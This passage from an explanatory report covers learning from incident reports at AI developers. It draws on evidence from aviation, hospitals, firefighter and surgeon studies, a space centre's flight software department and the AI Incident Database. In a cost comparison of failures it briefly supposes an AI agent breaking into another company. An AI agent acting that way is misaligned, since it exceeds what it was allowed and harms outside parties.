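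Feedback to the speaker should go through the collector, so that the owner never needs the speaker's name. The collector has to give it before destroying the link between names and accounts. After that, the collector can still publish a list for all staff of what changed, which findings the developer decided not to act on, and why. In one of the hospital studies that Stavropoulou and colleagues reviewed, most respondents believed that nobody investigated the incidents they reported, a belief that gives people little reason to report another.

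Another team at Johns Hopkins gave "Good Catch" awards to surgical staff who reported hazards. When the team published its results, 25 of the 29 improvements linked to the awards were still in place. That is encouraging, but four had lapsed even though a change linked to an award probably gets more attention than most. The later check should therefore test the safeguard, since a manager may sincerely say that it still works without having looked.

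The developer shouldn't judge the owner by whether reports decline. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warns that rewarding people for having no accidents can encourage them not to report any.

### What a story teaches, and how it can mislead

The rule "Never switch off copying without telling the data's owner" is clear, but it doesn't show colleagues how a careful engineer came to break it. They learn from Ruth's story that the disk was full, the dashboard row was green and the colleague who could have helped seemed to be asleep. They may then recognise a similar situation that the rule doesn't mention. A category such as "operational failure" is even less informative than the rule. Stavropoulou and colleagues cite Justin Waring's argument that reporting systems turn clinicians'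 detailed stories into abstract numbers, which makes them less useful for learning.

Experiments give this idea some support. In 2006 Wendy Joung, Beryl Hesketh and Andrew Neal trained 59 firefighters with case studies of real incidents. One group read about officers whose errors had severe consequences, and the other read about the same incidents without the errors. The first group was better at thinking through new situations afterwards. But both groups read stories, so the experiment can't show that a story teaches more than a rule.

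People also learn from making their own errors in training. Nina Keith and Michael Frese (2008) combined 24 studies of error management training, in which trainees explore a task, often learning a piece of software, and are told that mistakes are useful. These trainees did better than people who had other kinds of training, by 0.44 standard deviations on average. The advantage was 0.80 on tasks that differed from the training and 0.20 on similar ones. A developer could give new on-call staff a copy of Ruth's dashboard, where they can safely miss the early write lock.

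The best evidence that people learn from others' failures comes from a study of real work. Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino (2013) examined about 6,500 heart operations by 71 surgeons over ten years. Surgeons improved more after their own successes than their own failures, but more after their colleagues' failures than their colleagues' successes. The failures were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the surgeons or hospitals may explain part of this.

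A vivid story can also draw effort towards a rare problem. In an experiment published in 1980, Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett showed people a videotaped interview with a supposed prison guard, who came across as either humane or brutal. People who saw the humane guard thought better of guards in general. Telling them that he was highly unusual made almost no difference.

Suppose an alarming failure occurs once in a million agent runs and wastes 500 hours of work, while a dull one occurs once in a thousand runs and wastes two hours. Over a million runs, the alarming failure wastes 500 hours and the dull one 2,000. The developer should fix the dull one first, unless the alarming one could also lead to something much worse, such as an agent breaking into another company. It's safest to decide what to fix from log counts, and only then choose a story to explain the decision to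 staff.

### What reporting did for aviation

People who argue for collecting incident accounts usually cite aviation. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) explain in *From Incidents to Insights* that the AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation's databases, which many people credit with much of the improvement in air safety.

Reports have led to particular fixes, as is well documented. For example, an outsider can follow every step from pilots' reports about the painted X at Los Angeles airport to the airport's promise to change it, although the promise alone doesn't show that fewer pilots then made the mistake.

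The claim that reporting made flying safe in general is much harder to support. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that airline passengers' risk of death worldwide fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Over the same decades, airlines adopted more reliable engines, automatic warnings of high ground and other aircraft, better simulators, and training in how crews work together. Flying had also been getting safer for years before NASA began accepting reports in 1976. Reports probably helped with some of these improvements, but nobody can measure how much they contributed, because there is no similar airline industry without reporting to compare against.

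Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, adds that aviation had systematically investigated serious accidents for decades before it introduced reporting systems, so experienced investigators could follow up on reports. Hospitals copied aviation's reporting systems but mostly lacked people with that experience.

### What reporting did for medicine

Stavropoulou and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of incident reporting published between 1999 and early 2014. Eight compared it with other ways of finding incidents, such as reading patients' records, and gave no strong evidence that reporting worked better. The other 35 examined what the reports led to, and 33 of these had evidence that hospitals or regulators had corrected a procedure or technique. There was little evidence that these corrections made patients safer, or that reports changed an organisation's culture or its managers'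 underlying decisions. None of the studies explicitly examined whether reports reveal management causes such as a shortage of resources.

Training was a common response to reports, but only one of the 12 studies that mentioned it gave evidence that it had worked. In that study, at a British children's hospital, errors with intravenous drugs fell after nurses received training. The nurses were taking over the task from doctors at the time, which may explain some of the fall.

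Several other results look impressive but have similar problems:

| Change after reports | Result | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| A second person checks each drug that the pharmacy dispenses | Errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year | The numbers are small |
| Staff assess each patient's risk of falling | Fewer falls caused fractures | Nobody measured whether the improvement lasted |
| A secure hospital changes its staffing and adds therapy groups | Reported violence and self-harm fell over two years | Staff may have reported less |
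| A group of 36 US hospitals and affiliates makes many changes | Deaths fell by 26% after adjusting for how ill patients were | The group was running other safety programmes |

The clearest successes are in drug safety. Between 1969 and 2002, the US Food and Drug Administration received reports of suspected side effects and added many warnings to labels, and 75 products left the market over safety concerns. In Australia, use of the antibiotic flucloxacillin fell significantly after reports linked it to liver damage. These cases had a fairly clear definition of what to report and a regulator with the power to act, which most hospital departments lack.

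Stavropoulou and colleagues acknowledge that weak evidence of benefit may partly reflect how hard outcomes are to measure. They chose studies for relevance without screening them for quality, so some of the successes may be weaker than they look. But reporting also takes staff time, and they cite an estimate that filling in forms took up the equivalent of 1,184 full-time employees in Britain's National Health Service.

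Macrae blames the disappointing results on hospitals' focus on the quantity of reports. "We collect too much and do too little," he writes. About a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to the national system for England and Wales were falls, which hospitals could count in other ways. He thinks repeated reports of the same event show that the organisation learns poorly from them, even though its staff report well. He also opposes asking for ever more detail on the reporting form, because early reports are often wrong and the investigation should supply the detail. That fits with using a short form to find incidents and reserving long interviews for a few of them.

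Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens replied in *Opportunities for incident reporting* (2015) that their group had analysed over 50,000 primary care reports and developed a method for learning from them. They agreed that simply seeking more reports was a mistake. Macrae accepted in his *Author response* (2015) that such analysis can reveal the causes of common events and help set priorities, but maintained that collecting data still distracts many organisations from improving care together.

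Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh (2018), in *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, gave a fuller defence. One organisation in Wales used the group's methods to analyse reports of errors with drugs that prevent blood clots. After the resulting project, patients had fewer delays in leaving hospital and fewer cases of pneumonia and other complications. This is promising, though the paper describes no comparison group. They also cite PINCER, a randomised trial in which pharmacists used computer searches to reduce medication errors in general practice. The trial is stronger evidence, but by their account it grew out of descriptive and qualitative research, so it can't show what incident reports contribute. They concede that there are few reliable ways to turn lessons from incident reports into a lasting reduction in risk.

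The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether it's worth analysing huge collections of brief reports. Neither defends collecting reports that nobody follows up. *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (Leistikow, Mulder and colleagues, 2016) describes systems overwhelmed by the volume of reports. According to a summary by the patient safety website PSL Hub, it recommends focusing on how each healthcare provider learns from its own incidents. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, 2025) still lists a lack of feedback and too little organisational learning among the difficulties.

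An AI developer with 50 accounts from its staff could investigate every one of them, so it would have little excuse for only charting them by category.

### How lessons got lost at a space research centre

Lessons from failures can be lost even where numbers are small and failure is very expensive. For *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues interviewed ten engineers in the flight software department of a national space research centre, which supports about 15 missions. They chose the centre because they expected it to be good at learning from failures. They also conducted five interviews at other organisations in defence, healthcare, manufacturing and the car industry.

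None of the ten engineers had a formal process for learning from failures. One said they studied a problem to fix it, not to gain knowledge from it. Eight said that writing down lessons was informal and up to the individual. They passed on what they knew at daily meetings, over coffee, or by knocking on the door of the department's most experienced engineer. He was the only one to mention questionnaires meant to help teams learn from failures, and he admitted that people didn't use them.

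He also described a call from a project manager whose satellite wouldn't start. He recognised the fault at once, because somebody had fixed it three months earlier. That failure was serious enough to prompt a new test process and a research project, but such responses were rare. All ten engineers said they had repeatedly met the same kinds of problem.

The practice stayed informal partly because the engineers also did research, managed projects and dealt with bureaucracy. Projects usually ran out of money before it was time to gather lessons. Several engineers thought that coding guidelines, tests and reviews already prevented repeats. Some considered software cheaper to fix than hardware, although a colleague pointed out that getting approval for an update on the space station can take six months to a year. Another engineer predicted that everyone would hate whoever added a meeting for reflection.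 However, several of those who complained about a lack of time also thought that learning from failures would save time.

Engineers who wanted to reuse a lesson had trouble finding it, because it might be in a bug report, meeting notes, a chat channel or a wiki with a poor search function. The centre's software guidelines ran to 150–200 pages, and nobody enforced the requirement to document issues. Six of the ten engineers said knowledge disappeared when people left. One had joined just before her senior colleague left, and was then on her own with no experience.

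At least one lesson lasted. When a problem kept coming back, a team wrote instructions on what to do and what to avoid, and shared them. New members followed the instructions, and the engineer who described this said the problem had not returned.

Anandayuvaraj and colleagues disclose that the lead author was a summer intern at the centre, and that two of the ten interviewees were his supervisors and co-authors, who had also suggested whom to interview. These two gave feedback on the analysis but took no other part in it. A bigger limitation is that nobody counted how often failures recurred or compared the department with one that had a formal process. The interviews are good evidence of how lessons get lost, but not that more procedure would prevent this. The unused questionnaires suggest that a new form would achieve little unless using it were part of somebody's job.

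### What AI developers have shown publicly

The public record up to late 2026 rarely shows whether an employee's account led to a change at an AI developer. OpenAI's rule on pausing the activity behind severe alerts is one of the most specific changes made after an incident. But OpenAI hasn't explained why its on-call staff advised in June that a run could continue, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff's accounts influenced the rule.

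The best traceable example of accounts changing practice comes from the professor who kept a diary while building software with AI agents. Davis and colleagues could connect his notes about problems to the checks he then added to the code. But he was working alone, so he could fix whatever he noticed without persuading anyone or risking his job.

Public databases rarely record how organisations responded to an incident. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025 and found only 48 with a tagged response, such as an acknowledgement from the developer or the organisation using the system. Since the database's editors began seeking such responses, only 5.8% of new incidents had received one. A response also need not mention any change. Richards and colleagues contrast this with the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae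 could identify 24 sources of risk in that case because official investigators had published their findings.

AI developers may well make unpublished changes after internal reviews, so none of this shows that they ignore their staff. Publishing some details would help attackers, but a developer could safely publish totals. In an invented example, it might report that 40 staff accounts produced 25 findings, that 18 led to changes, and that 15 of those changes passed a trial six months later. An embedded assessor could check a few of these changes against the original accounts.

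### How long a lesson lasts

Ruth's rule is that an early write means a misdirected test. This works only because models take half an hour to load. If a new system loads them in two minutes, her rule will raise false alarms about ordinary jobs. Lessons about a particular model's behavior can become outdated just as quickly.

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that half of all such lessons are out of date after four months. At that rate, only one in eight would still hold after a year. If staff had added lessons to a wiki steadily for two years and never removed any, about a quarter of the entries would be valid. Engineers who kept finding bad advice in it would sensibly stop looking. A large archive can therefore be less useful than a short list that someone maintains.

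Lessons about how people work with machines tend to last longer. Fitts and Jones's categories of control error, for example, still worked four decades later, and Anandayuvaraj and colleagues found that engineers faced obstacles researchers had described two decades earlier. At an AI developer, the lessons most likely to still apply after a change of model are that people switch off safeguards when they run short of space or time, stop reading alerts that are usually false, and hesitate to interrupt a colleague's work without clear authority.

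It helps to record the condition each lesson depends on ("while models take more than ten minutes to load") and to review the lessons whenever the developer introduces a new model or tool. An automatic test is better, because it keeps running after the people who remember the incident have left. But tests and warnings can also become outdated, and an engineer who finds one that keeps going off may delete it without knowing why it exists. A link to a short, anonymous account of the incident would let the engineer judge whether the danger has gone.
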